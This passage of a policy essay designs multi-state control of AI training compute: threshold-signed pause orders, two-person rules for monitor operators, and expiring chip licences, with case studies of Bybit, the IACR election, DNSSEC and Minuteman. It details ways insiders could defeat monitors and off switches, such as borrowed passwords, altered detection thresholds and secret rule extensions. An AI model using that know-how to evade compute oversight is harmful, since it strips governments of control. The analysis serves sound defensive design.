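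A FROST signature looks like one made by a single signer. The chip needs only one public key and a short check, but the signature doesn't show which three states approved the order. E would want to know that after a wrongful pause. The coordinator could keep the individual parts, which identify the holders, but E would then depend on the coordinator's records. Alternatively, each state could have its own key, and the chips could count the valid signatures. This makes messages longer, and every chip needs a new key whenever a member changes. For orders that a government might later have to answer for, separate signatures are probably worth the trouble.

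### Creating, refreshing and replacing shares

The simplest way to create the key is to have a trusted dealer do it. According to Connolly and colleagues, the holders must trust the dealer to choose good random numbers, keep the secrets confidential and delete them afterwards. If A is the dealer and keeps a copy of the key, A can control the chips alone, and the other four cannot find out until A uses the copy.

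Joint key generation needs no dealer. Each state chooses its own secret and polynomial, and sends every other state one point on the polynomial. Each state then adds up the points it received, and the total is its share of a key that equals the sum of the five secrets. If the secrets are 4, 9, 1, 16 and 9, the key is 39, or 5 modulo 17, but no state knows more than its own contribution. A state could try to disrupt the process by sending points that don't lie on one curve. To prevent this, each state also publishes commitments to its polynomial, which let the others check their points without learning its secret.

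A thief who steals one share this year and two more over the next few years would eventually have enough to sign. The states can stop this by refreshing the shares from time to time. They jointly create a polynomial whose value at zero is 0 and add its points to their shares, which changes every share and leaves the key alone. With g(x) = 4x + x², the shares change as follows:

| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
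|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| E | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The new shares of A, B and C give 3(15) − 3(14) + 2 = 5, as before. A thief with A's old share and the new shares of B and C gets 3(10) − 3(14) + 2 = −10, or 7 modulo 17, which is wrong. The chips need no change because the public key is the same.

Replacing a holder works in a similar way. If the states want to swap E for a new member, F, at least three of the current holders divide their own shares among the new group, and each member combines the pieces it receives into a new share. The new shares lie on a different curve that hides the same key, so E's old share can't be combined with them. The group can change its threshold at the same time.

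Refreshing the shares doesn't stop the old ones from working together. If C and D kept their old shares, they could join E and sign valid orders, and nobody can verify that a government has deleted a number. Refreshing therefore protects well against thieves but does little when members fall out. After a serious dispute, the states would need a new key and would have to get every chip to accept it in place of the old one.

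### Preventing two conflicting orders

A dishonest holder can also sign two orders that contradict each other. Suppose every order has a serial number and honest holders sign only one order per number. Under 3-of-5, A, B and C sign order 12, which pauses the site in E. C then joins D and E in signing a different order 12, which lets the run continue. Both orders have valid signatures. E's operator shows the second one to the inspectors, and the chips follow whichever order reached them.

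To rule this out, take any two groups of k holders. Together they fill 2k places, but there are only n holders, so at least 2k − n of them belong to both groups. If f holders are dishonest, the overlap must be larger than f. It then contains at least one honest holder, who would never have signed both orders:

2k − n > f

The honest holders must also be able to act when the dishonest ones refuse to sign, and there are only n − f of them:

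k ≤ n − f

Putting the largest permitted k into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to:

n > 3f

Five states can protect themselves against one dishonest holder, but only with a 4-of-5 rule. Protecting against two takes at least seven states and a 5-of-7 rule, and protecting against three takes ten states and a 7-of-10 rule. With only 2f + 1 holders, f dishonest ones could still help produce two contradictory orders.

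A 4-of-5 threshold has a serious drawback for the five states, because E could block every order with the help of one other state. They might do better to keep 3-of-5 and make contradictory orders harmless. If the chips treat any valid pause as binding for seven days and ignore contrary orders until it ends, C gains nothing by signing both orders. But then nobody can lift a mistaken pause early. Separate signatures would also discourage double-signing, because C's signature on two conflicting orders would prove that C cheated, although the proof may arrive after the run has finished.

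### An election lost with one key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main scholarly body for people who study codes and ciphers, held an online election for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November 2025. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to read the result. All three had to take part, so that no two of them could conspire to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

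Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had permanently lost his key, Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association threw out the election and held a second one from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters. The trustee who lost his key resigned, and the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule for the keys.

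The second vote closed 34 days after the first, a gap longer than E's whole training run. The organisation's specialists presumably knew that a method for surviving a lost share had existed since 1979. But the software they used, Helios, did not support thresholds below the full number of trustees, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of Security Cryptography Whatever, a podcast by security engineers.

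Suppose that each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key. A 3-of-3 rule then fails 14% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule only 0.7%. However, 2-of-3 lets any two trustees conspire, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Commenters on security expert Bruce Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed this out, and one of them proposed 3-of-5 instead. Under 3-of-5 it still takes three people to conspire, and the chance of failure falls to about 0.1%, so the association needed spare trustees more than a lower threshold.

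There is no reason to doubt the association's statement that this loss was an accident. But the election page could show only that one trustee had not uploaded anything, and it would have looked the same if he had refused. In an enforcement system with a 5-of-5 rule, E could claim on day ten that it had lost its key. Even if the other states did not believe it, they still could not send the order.

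### Three valid signatures on a false transaction

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a cold wallet, which stores funds offline. Moving the funds required approval from at least three people. On 21 February 2025, three employees approved what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves emptied the wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, and calls the hack the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded.

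The thieves, who worked for North Korea, took the money without breaking the cryptography or stealing the signers' keys. They had got into the systems of Safe{Wallet}, the product Bybit used to collect approvals. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how they replaced some of the code behind the page Bybit's employees saw. The new code targeted only Bybit's wallets, so other customers had little chance of noticing it. The page showed an ordinary transfer, but the message the employees signed gave the thieves complete control of the wallet. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that three of the six signers gave valid signatures and that the money was gone within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes on Ethereum.

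The six keys were separate, but Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers relied on the same compromised page to see what they were signing. They could have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without verifying the full details there.

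More careful checking would probably have helped more than requiring more signatures. Suppose each signer has a one-in-ten chance of checking the device properly, and anyone who does so raises the alarm. A false transaction then gets past three signers 73% of the time. Requiring all six signatures would reduce this to 53%, but a single absent employee could then freeze the company's money. If each signer checked properly half the time, three signers would let through only 12.5% of false transactions.

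An enforcement system could fail in the same way. Suppose A's engineers supply the software that five officials use to read orders before signing them. The screen shows a request to inspect one building in E, but the actual message is an order for every chip to accept a new public key that belongs to A. If three officials sign it, A can then command the chips alone. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message so that they don't become "signing oracles" that approve whatever arrives. Here, each state would build its own device to decode the order, and the officials would read the results to one another over the telephone before signing.

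The Bybit signers also lost everything in the wallet at once because one approval could change who controlled it. The states could set stricter rules for orders that change who has control. A request to pause one site for a week might need three signatures and take effect immediately, while a change of keys might need four and take effect only after two weeks, so that someone has time to read it.

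### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect the answers against forgery, and each signature depends on a key that a higher authority has signed, up to a single root key. Someone who could use the root key alone could help send people to false sites without their software detecting the forgery. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its IANA department.

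Staff sign with the root key at ceremonies in secure facilities, which volunteers from the internet community must attend. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, normal use requires the credentials of three of seven Crypto Officers. Recovering certain master material requires five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders, who are a different group. Other staff control the safes and the hardware. A routine ceremony can therefore go ahead with four of the seven officers absent. Recovery is rare and dangerous, and three absent share holders are enough to prevent it.

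In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the volunteers describes attending in person, watching the entire signing process, and checking the serial numbers, seals and tamper-evident bags. He has a physical key to one of the inner boxes, while others have keys to the safes that contain the boxes. Much of the protection therefore comes from locks and witnesses. Unlike FROST, this arrangement controls access to equipment that uses the root key, so the holders must also trust the equipment.

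The organisers plan for people to leave. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve backup representatives, from places including Morocco, Taiwan, Canada and the Netherlands. Two of the recovery holders have served since 2010, and others replaced earlier holders in 2022 and 2024. The cryptologists' association had no backup trustees when its trustee lost his key.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases, but the holders' task is relatively easy. None of them gains anything if the ceremony fails, and they know from the script what they will sign. They have to notice a broken seal or a departure from the procedure. They don't have to decide whether a government is lying about a data centre, and none of them works for that government. Spare holders help when someone is ill or loses a key, but they don't help if E orders its officials not to sign, because E's spare officials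 will refuse too.

The ceremony is also slow because people have to travel to it. The delay would be tolerable for creating the five states' key or replacing a holder, and perhaps for pausing a thirty-day run, but it would be too long if the states had to stop a breach within hours.

### If the mathematics fails

Shamir's scheme is safe against any amount of computing power, but the signatures are not. Anyone can see the public key, but calculating the private key from it means solving the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Someone who found one could sign alone, whatever the threshold.

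That risk is less remote than it was a year ago. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement says these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) identifies the affected type as elliptic-curve cryptography and says that RSA, an older type, is unaffected. Every version of FROST in the 2024 specification uses elliptic curves.

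The companies say that the new post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. FROST offers no post-quantum security. The states could instead give each holder a separate post-quantum key and have the chips count signatures, which would also show who had signed. They would be wise to do this before making the chips, since a chip that can check only one kind of signature is hard to fix later. The timing of such changes can be awkward. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), written before the December news, would move the root key from RSA to an elliptic-curve method.

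### What a valid signature proves

As long as the mathematics holds, a valid threshold signature proves that someone used at least three of the five shares to approve exactly that order. Separate signatures also prove whose keys were used. A therefore can't invent B's approval or alter an order after B has signed it. B also can't easily deny its signature if the pause turns out to have been a mistake.

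B's approval of an order proves only that someone used B's share of the key. B and C could give A copies of their shares in return for a trade deal, and A could then sign alone for years while every order appeared to have three approvals. Hardware that never reveals its share makes copying harder, though B could still lend A the device.

A signature also doesn't show that the key-holder signed freely. If A threatens to cut off D's gas supply, D's signature looks the same as a willing one. Some alarm systems have a duress code, which appears to work but secretly fails, and a key-holder's device could have one too. This might work against a burglar, but it wouldn't help D for long, because A would see that the chips were still running.

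The cryptography also cannot verify that the signers made the right decision. If the monitor mistakes ordinary use for a training run and three honest states believe it, they will sign a wrongful order and the chips will carry it out. Three states can also block a justified order by choosing to ignore a real breach, because the order will then lack the signatures it needs.

The threshold also works only on machines that check for it. Anyone who can cut the power can stop a run without a signature, and a technician with access to the chips may be able to remove the check and let the run continue.

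## Two-person rules for operators

Even if every chip checks an order for three states' signatures, people still have to maintain the monitor, load its software and work the power switches. Under a two-person rule, each critical step requires a second qualified person, with separate means of access and enough knowledge to notice if the first does something wrong. The rule extends the division of control from those who decide, under a threshold such as 3-of-5, to those who carry out the decision. The best-documented example is the two-person rule for US nuclear weapons.

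### What counts as a pair

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets up "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must have passed a reliability screening, completed safety training and been assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* adds that each person must be "in a position to detect" a wrong operation, so an expert who isn't watching the work doesn't count.

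Under the Air Force rule, staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering occurred. This makes the rule fairly easy to audit, because an inspector only has to show that somebody was alone with the equipment. Each member of a pair must also step in to stop a wrong act and report it at once.

Two people with only interim certification can't form a pair, and a guard who controls entry to a zone can't pair up with someone inside it. People with "Sigma 14" access know how someone might set off a weapon without authority, so the U.S. Department of Defense also bars them from teams that could reach one. The five states could similarly keep engineers who know how to fool the monitor away from the desk where operators close its alerts. But those engineers are the most likely to notice subtle tampering, so the states might want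 them as auditors.

### How two officers launch a missile

Only the president can order the use of Minuteman missiles, the long-range nuclear missiles that the United States keeps in underground silos. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how, after such an order, a command centre confirms the president's identity and sends the launch crews a message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time and several codes. The crews compare some of the codes with a card from a locked safe to check that the order is authentic.

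Another code unlocks the missiles. An officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares this step to cocking a pistol. At the set time, both officers in a launch centre turn their switches together. At one centre, according to the National Park Service, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both at once.

The two officers have then cast one vote, and the missiles need two. The second can come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five launch centres with two officers each, and any two centres can supply the votes. Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. This assumes that the six make up three full crews, leaving two crews to vote. Four officers in four different crews could block a launch, because each would deprive a centre of its vote,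 unless the airborne command post supplied the missing vote.

This arrangement puts a 2-of-2 rule inside a 2-of-5 rule, which makes the ten officers together more dependable than any one of them and far harder to misuse. If each officer obeys a valid order with probability 0.9, a crew votes with probability 0.81, and at least two of the five crews vote 99.4% of the time. If each officer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being willing to join an unauthorised launch, and the crews already have the codes, the chance that two complete crews are willing is about one in ten million.

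These figures assume that the officers behave independently. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) warned against that assumption. Its committee of scientists and officials noted that people in similar surroundings tend to act alike, and that aircraft hijackings come in spurts. The committee also thought that two people might be too few for some tasks in a system that could fire 50 missiles at once.

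A launch centre can also send an inhibit order to stop a launch that another centre has begun. If one centre tries to inhibit an authorised launch, several others can override it, so no crew has a lasting veto. The 1961 U.S. Air Force committee found a dangerous flaw in the original design. After a launch order and an inhibit order, the missiles stayed primed until someone visited every silo to reset them, and a single launch order from a different centre would fire them. The committee wanted the system to reset itself after a short delay, without letting any one officer block launches permanently.

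An enforcement system could have the same flaw. If one operator approves a pause and another cancels it, the system must remove the first approval from the queue. Otherwise, one more person's approval a week later could trigger the pause.

The committee also found that one person could bypass the voting. Someone with access to a silo's decoders during maintenance could learn the launch codes and, with enough time, generate both votes and fire the whole squadron. The committee recommended sending several guards with each maintenance team and building decoders that would erase their codes as soon as anyone opened the device. A monitor would need similar protection, because a technician who can read both operators' credentials can act as both.

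The launch officers confirm that the order is genuine, but they don't decide whether to go to war. They have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order, and General Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that anyone who received an order when there was no obvious crisis should ask the president for more information. But the president is still the only controller. Likewise, if A employed all the monitor's operators, pairing them would protect A from a rogue employee without protecting E from A. The states could instead draw each pair from two countries. The US Air Force rule already lets foreign nationals serve in pairs at allied bases.

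### "Always" and "never"

Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that nuclear command faces an "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always be usable when the president orders their use, or an enemy might be tempted to strike first, but they must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one requirement often hurt the other. For example, giving junior commanders authority to fire makes it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal with a surprise attack, but raises the risk that somebody fires without good reason.

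In the Minuteman system, the coded locks, paired keys and second vote help prevent an unauthorized launch ("never"), while the spare crews, override and airborne command post help ensure that an authorized launch goes ahead ("always"). The designers made it hard for one person to start a launch, then added more pairs so that one person couldn't stop it. A two-person rule with only one pair balances these goals much worse, because either member can block the act by refusing or failing to turn up.

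For an enforcement system, a missed action is a failure of "always" and a wrongful action is a failure of "never". The states can give more weight to "always" than nuclear planners do, because they can end a mistaken pause, whereas nobody can recall a missile. They also have more time. Knight-Boyle reports that a president might have less than ten minutes to respond to an incoming attack, while operators pausing a thirty-day run could usually spend an hour checking the order.

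### Thor: one key for each state

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor missiles at British air bases. Under the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned the missiles and British crews operated them, but the United States kept ownership and custody of the nuclear warheads. A launch was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament that it would take a "joint positive decision" (Hansard, 1958), so neither government could treat the other's silence as consent.

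At first the Americans considered storing the warheads together at one base, but making the missiles ready could then have taken up to 57 hours. The two countries kept the warheads with the missiles instead and used two keys. A British officer's key started the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Keeping the warheads with the missiles reduced the launch time to 15 minutes, but protection then depended on a lock and an officer instead of the distance between them.

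The agreement left room for argument about who was in charge, and it didn't explain how the two governments would reach a decision in a crisis. In March 1958 an MP complained in the Commons that the Americans still thought they had operational control, as Hansard records. That June, Prime Minister Macmillan and President Eisenhower concluded the Murphy–Dean Agreement, which set out how they would consult each other, according to *A matter of joint decision*. The five states would need a similar procedure, since two officers with keys can't do much if their governments haven't agreed on who may give the order.

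The Thor missiles used a 2-of-2 rule, so either government could prevent a launch. That suited both governments, because neither was the target and the missiles stayed on the ground unless both agreed. If E held one of the two keys needed to pause its own site, it would refuse to turn it. Dual keys are better suited to restarting a site after a pause. E's operators could hold one key and officers from another state the other, and the chips would stay off until both groups turned their keys.

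### Two-party authorisation at an AI developer

AI developers use a similar rule to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. When Anthropic adopted its stricter ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to the weights among more than 100 controls.

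Anthropic's fuller report also describes limits on how fast data can leave its network. A thief who gets around the approval still has to move a very large file, and the limits give security staff time to notice. The two measures can fail for different reasons, so adding the limits gives more protection than adding a third approver would.

These controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. An enforcement system would face governments, which can threaten an operator's family or place two agents on the same shift. When both approvers work for one company, the rule protects the company from a dishonest employee but gives outsiders little protection against its managers, who could instruct both approvers.

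### Which acts need two people

The operators of the five states' monitor would perform many different acts, and requiring two people for all of them would make the system slow and easier to block. One possible division is:

| Act | People needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | One | A second person could silence a true alarm |
| Save a copy of the records | One | Copying destroys no evidence |
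| Change a detection rule | Two, from different states | A small change can hide many sites |
| Suppress or close an alert | Two, from different states | Nobody may look at the case again |
| Repair the monitor or load software | Two | A technician could bypass the other rules |
| Carry out a pause order | Two, with other pairs in reserve | One person could pause the wrong site |
| Hold up a pause order that looks false | One, for an hour | Other pairs can check and override |
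| Restart a paused site | Two, from different states | The run could finish before anyone objects |

Either operator should be able to raise an alarm alone, because an alarm only prompts others to investigate. Suppose two operators each have an independent 70% chance of noticing the signs of a secret training run. They catch 91% of such runs if either can raise the alarm, but only 49% if both must agree, and an operator loyal to E can reduce that 49% to zero by refusing to agree.

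Letting one person raise an alarm leads to more false alarms. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming missile. Knight-Boyle reports that the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message. An alarm raised by one person should therefore go to the analysts, and it shouldn't pause anything or reach the public until they have examined it.

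Changes to detection rules need more protection than they might seem to, because an operator can use them to hide sites without suppressing any alerts. For example, if an operator raises the monitor's threshold from 20 to 40 megawatts, the monitor no longer flags sites between those sizes.

The pair who carry out a pause should check the order's signatures, site address and duration. They shouldn't reconsider whether the pause is wise, because that would give two technicians a veto over the states' vote. If they find a fault, they can hold the order for an hour and say why. A second pair then checks it, much as other launch centres can override one that inhibits a launch.

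The states would also need an exception for emergencies. The Air Force allows people to depart from the rule when there is an immediate threat to safety or to the security of a weapon, but it doesn't count war exercises as emergencies. At a data centre, one person could be allowed to cut the power to a burning building. The exception should not cover restarting the chips, or E could declare an emergency whenever it wanted to end a pause.

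### How the rule decays

Feaver calls one cause of decay the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior officials restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds, which the officials may not know about or fully understand. He says past reviews of nuclear command found problems with rules and people more often than with equipment.

According to Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had served in a launch crew, Minuteman officers slept on duty "all along" in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force knowingly ignored it. Blair also says that until 1977 the unlock code, which was meant to keep a crew from acting without orders, was eight zeros. Every crew knew it, so the code gave no protection against the crews themselves.

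The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. But Blair quotes an instruction in a 1973 manual to keep the code switches at zero under normal conditions, and notes that the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. He also quotes an official history from 1977 describing a plan to remove the code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order. This is good evidence that the crews had been able to unlock the missiles by themselves, whatever the digits were.

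The Air Force made this change so that one officer could sleep while the other stayed on duty. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* dates the move to single 24-hour shifts to July 1977, which fits Blair's account. The Air Force had relaxed a rule that people were breaking and replaced it with a lock that didn't depend on their obedience. Once the code came from outside, an officer who was awake alone couldn't unlock the missiles.

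Shared passwords could have the same effect on a monitor as the eight zeros. If an operator on the night shift has a colleague's password, one person can submit a request and approve it, and the log will show two names. Personal hardware keys would make this harder. But operators will lend those too if the states provide too few people to cover the night shift, so hiring a third operator may do more good than issuing another warning.

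Approval by habit is harder to see. Suppose the first operator wrongly closes 2% of real alerts, and the second catches 80% of those mistakes when reading the case properly. The pair then misses only 0.4% of real alerts. If the second operator reads just one case in four and approves the rest unread, the figure rises to 1.6%. The first operator may also become careless, expecting the second to catch any mistakes. If this raises the first operator's error rate to 3%, the pair misses 2.4% of real alerts, more than the 2% that one careful operator would miss alone.

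The Air Force's missile developers raised a similar objection in 1961, when the committee considered posting someone beside each silo with a switch to disable the missile. They warned that people would relax other precautions. The committee replied that training could deal with this. That may be too optimistic, because the committee also saw how dull the work was. It wrote that for a launch officer "the well done job is doing nothing", and it wanted a study of how crews respond to repeated false alarms.

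A junior operator may also approve whatever a senior one proposes. Wiese mentions that the commander of a missile crew trains the deputy on the job, so the deputy has to check the work of the person who teaches and assesses them. The 1961 committee recommended a simple barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch, which would make it harder for one to threaten or copy the other. During repairs, however, the two people must watch each other closely. The monitor's operators could follow both practices by watching each other while working on equipment but judging alerts separately. Each would record a decision before seeing the other's, and someone other than the senior operator would supervise the junior one.

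Putting the two operators in separate rooms won't help if both read the same AI summary. If the summary leaves out the one reading that points to a training run, both will probably close the alert. The Bybit signers made this kind of mistake when they all trusted one compromised screen. US missile warning is a better model because, as Knight-Boyle explains, it compares two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as ground radars and infrared satellites. One of the monitor's operators could examine the site's power readings while the other examined its network traffic, and each could write down their own view before seeing the AI's summary.

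The states might want to use an AI system as the second checker, since it wouldn't get bored and could read every alert in full. It would be useful as an extra check on the two people, but replacing one of them with it would be risky if the engineers who maintain the monitor could also retrain the checker, because they would then control both. Feaver notes that removing people from the nuclear launch sequence has been possible for decades, and that every generation of leaders has considered this foolhardy. He argues that people introduce risks but can also notice that something is wrong and stop.

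### Testing whether the second person checks

Even if every act in the log has two approvals, the operators may have given them out of habit, so refusals are better evidence of careful checking. With the error rates used above, the first operator would wrongly try to close about 200 of every 10,000 real alerts, and a careful second operator would refuse about 160 of those requests. If the log for that many real alerts showed no refusals, either the first operator never makes mistakes or the second isn't checking. Operators should therefore record the reason for each refusal, and the states should make sure that refusing doesn't harm anyone's career.

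The states can test the second operator by planting false requests, such as a request to close an alert about a site that is plainly running a large training job. If operators refuse all 59 planted requests, the states can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such requests would get through. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would get through, they would need 299 refusals in a row. The planted requests must look like real ones and should include both obvious and difficult cases. They would also relieve the boredom that worried the 1961 committee, because operators would regularly have something to find.

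Auditors should also test whether one person can get around the two-person rule. An auditor could ask a technician to try to change a detection rule alone, using a borrowed password, a maintenance account or an emergency exception. Under the Air Force's standard, the two-person rule has failed if the technician had the opportunity to make the change alone, even without making it. The auditor should repeat the test during repairs and software updates. The 1961 committee's engineers noted that major accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed some safeguards.

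The same danger applies to tests of the pause itself. A planted order could stop a real site, or operators could mistake a real order for a drill. The states could let operators complete every step without knowing which orders were tests, and block the test orders at the final switch. The United States simulates Minuteman launches twice a year, but the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the performance figures remain classified and argues that the official methods may overstate reliability. The five states would have to share their results, including failures, with one another, since none has much reason to trust a test another state ran in secret.

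## Chip licences that expire and what happens when nobody agrees

Operators can pause a run only after the states agree on an order, and E can try to delay or prevent that agreement. Operating licences don't require an order, because a chip stops or runs only limited work once its licence expires. The other states can end E's run by declining to sign the next licence.

Expiring licences also avoid a weakness of stop signals. The owner of a chip controls which messages reach it, and so can block a stop signal. But an owner who blocks all messages also blocks new licences, and the chip stops working when its current licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes expiring licences as the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

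### When silence stops the chips

Suppose a chip needs signatures from m of n states to keep running. Blocking a renewal takes n − m + 1 refusals, as blocking a vote does, but a blocked renewal stops the chip. With five states, a chip that needs one signature keeps running unless all five refuse, while a chip that needs five signatures stops if any state refuses.

The table also shows how often licences would lapse by accident if every state wanted to renew but each independently missed 5% of renewals, for example because an official was ill or had lost a key.

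| Signatures needed to keep running | Refusals needed to stop | Accidental lapse at one renewal | At least one accidental lapse in a year of weekly renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | under 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 70% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23% | almost 100% |

A licence that needs five signatures would get through four weekly renewals only 36% of the time, even if nobody disagreed. The states could allow a few days' grace for late signatures, but a state breaking the rules would get the same extra days.

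Three states can stop E's run under either a 3-of-5 licence or a 3-of-5 pause order, but a state that does nothing helps E under a pause order and hurts it under a licence. Suppose again that A and B want to stop the run, C wants more evidence, D does not answer and E objects. A pause order gets only two approvals, so the run continues. A licence gets at most two signatures, from C and E, so the run stops.

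Delay then works against E, which needs two other signatures every week. It also gives A a new way to abuse the system. A can harm an innocent competitor by repeatedly asking for another test until the licence runs out, without having to accuse anyone.

The length of the licence matters as much as the number of signatures. On day ten, E's run has 20 days left. If the current licence is equally likely to be at any point in its term, the chance that it expires before the run finishes is 22% for a 90-day licence, 67% for a 30-day licence and 100% for a weekly one. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that frequent renewals burden operators. They suggest one-way data links, which could bring licences into a secure site without letting any data out.

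A site can use an expiring licence without an internet connection. A courier can deliver the licence, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a chip can check it by itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a licence that expires after a set number of calculations rather than days. The five states could use such a licence to approve a large run a tenth at a time, inspecting the site before approving more.

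### Rules built into the chip

A licence lets governments treat each site differently. Petrie and colleagues also propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would hold all chips to the same rules. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor, and all data and instructions would pass through that processor. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the AI chip permanently. The design would be public, because E would be unlikely to trust a secret design from A.

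A guarantee processor could produce signed reports about a model, such as that it took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about it. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a computing cap.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how states might change those rules. In their basic design, a small group of major states or blocs controls the rules, and every member must sign each change. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, perhaps three months, measured by a clock in the device. If the owner hasn't installed a new version by then, the device locks down. If the members can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

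Requiring every state to approve new rules makes it hard to turn the rules against any one state. But chip owners might ignore new rules they dislike, so the old rules expire. Expiry alone would let one state shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign new rules, so a majority can extend the old ones. Among five states, any one can block a new rule, and any three can extend the old rules or lock down every chip in the system by refusing to extend them.

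### A failed negotiation, month by month

Suppose the five states adopt this design, and the first version of the rules runs from 1 January to 31 March.

In January, researchers publish a training method that needs only a tenth as much computing. Companies can now stay under the cap and still train the kind of model it was supposed to prevent, so A proposes cutting the cap to a tenth of its current level.

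In February, B, C and D agree, but E refuses because its companies are preparing a run just below the old cap. The other four signatures have no effect without E's. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that under a unanimity rule, the controller most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for everyone, and that a larger group is likely to contain a more reckless controller.

On 28 March, shortly before the expiry date, A, B and C sign an extension that keeps the old rules in force until 30 June. Without a provision for extensions, E could have threatened to let every chip in the five states lock down on 1 April unless the others dropped a tariff.

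In April and May, E's companies carry out their thirty-day run, which breaks no rule because the old cap still applies. The extension keeps everyone's chips running, but it also gives E the rules it wanted.

In June, A, B and C consider refusing a second extension. D and E would be one signature short, and every chip would lock down on 1 July. This threat gives the majority some leverage over E, but the chips in the majority's own hospitals, banks and laboratories would lock down too. If A has ten times as many chips as E, A has more to lose, and E may well expect A to give in. If A does, the old cap lasts until the end of September and the states are in the same position as in March.

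If A had instead proposed raising the cap, E's refusal would have kept the lower one. Requiring unanimity for changes and extending the existing rules when states disagree favours the rules they began with, so they should choose the first version knowing it might last for years.

Petrie and Aarne describe a partial remedy, which is to require fewer signatures for some changes. The states could agree at the start that any four of them may move the cap within a certain range. Under that rule, A's proposal would have passed in February. Updates can also change who has to sign later updates, and the states would be wise to keep requiring unanimity for changes of that kind.

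### Other ways to set the signatures

If four of five signatures were enough for any change, E could not have blocked the lower cap alone. But the other four could write a rule against E, such as one that slows a type of chip used mostly in E, as Aarne and Petrie warn. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a state needs two votes to block such a change, so powerful states would bargain for extra votes until they could block changes alone. States might accept the risk if they couldn't predict who would be outvoted, but a state with very large data centres can predict this fairly well.

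If one signature is enough for an extension, the chips shut down only if all five states refuse to sign. However, a state could sign the new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

All five states have signed the new rules, so any state that signs a secret extension has signed both versions. Requiring more signatures makes this kind of cheating harder and a lockdown easier. With a 3-of-5 threshold, it takes three states to cheat and three to cause a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie point out that if there are only three blocs, a majority is two, so two blocs could use the threat of a lockdown to extract concessions from the third.

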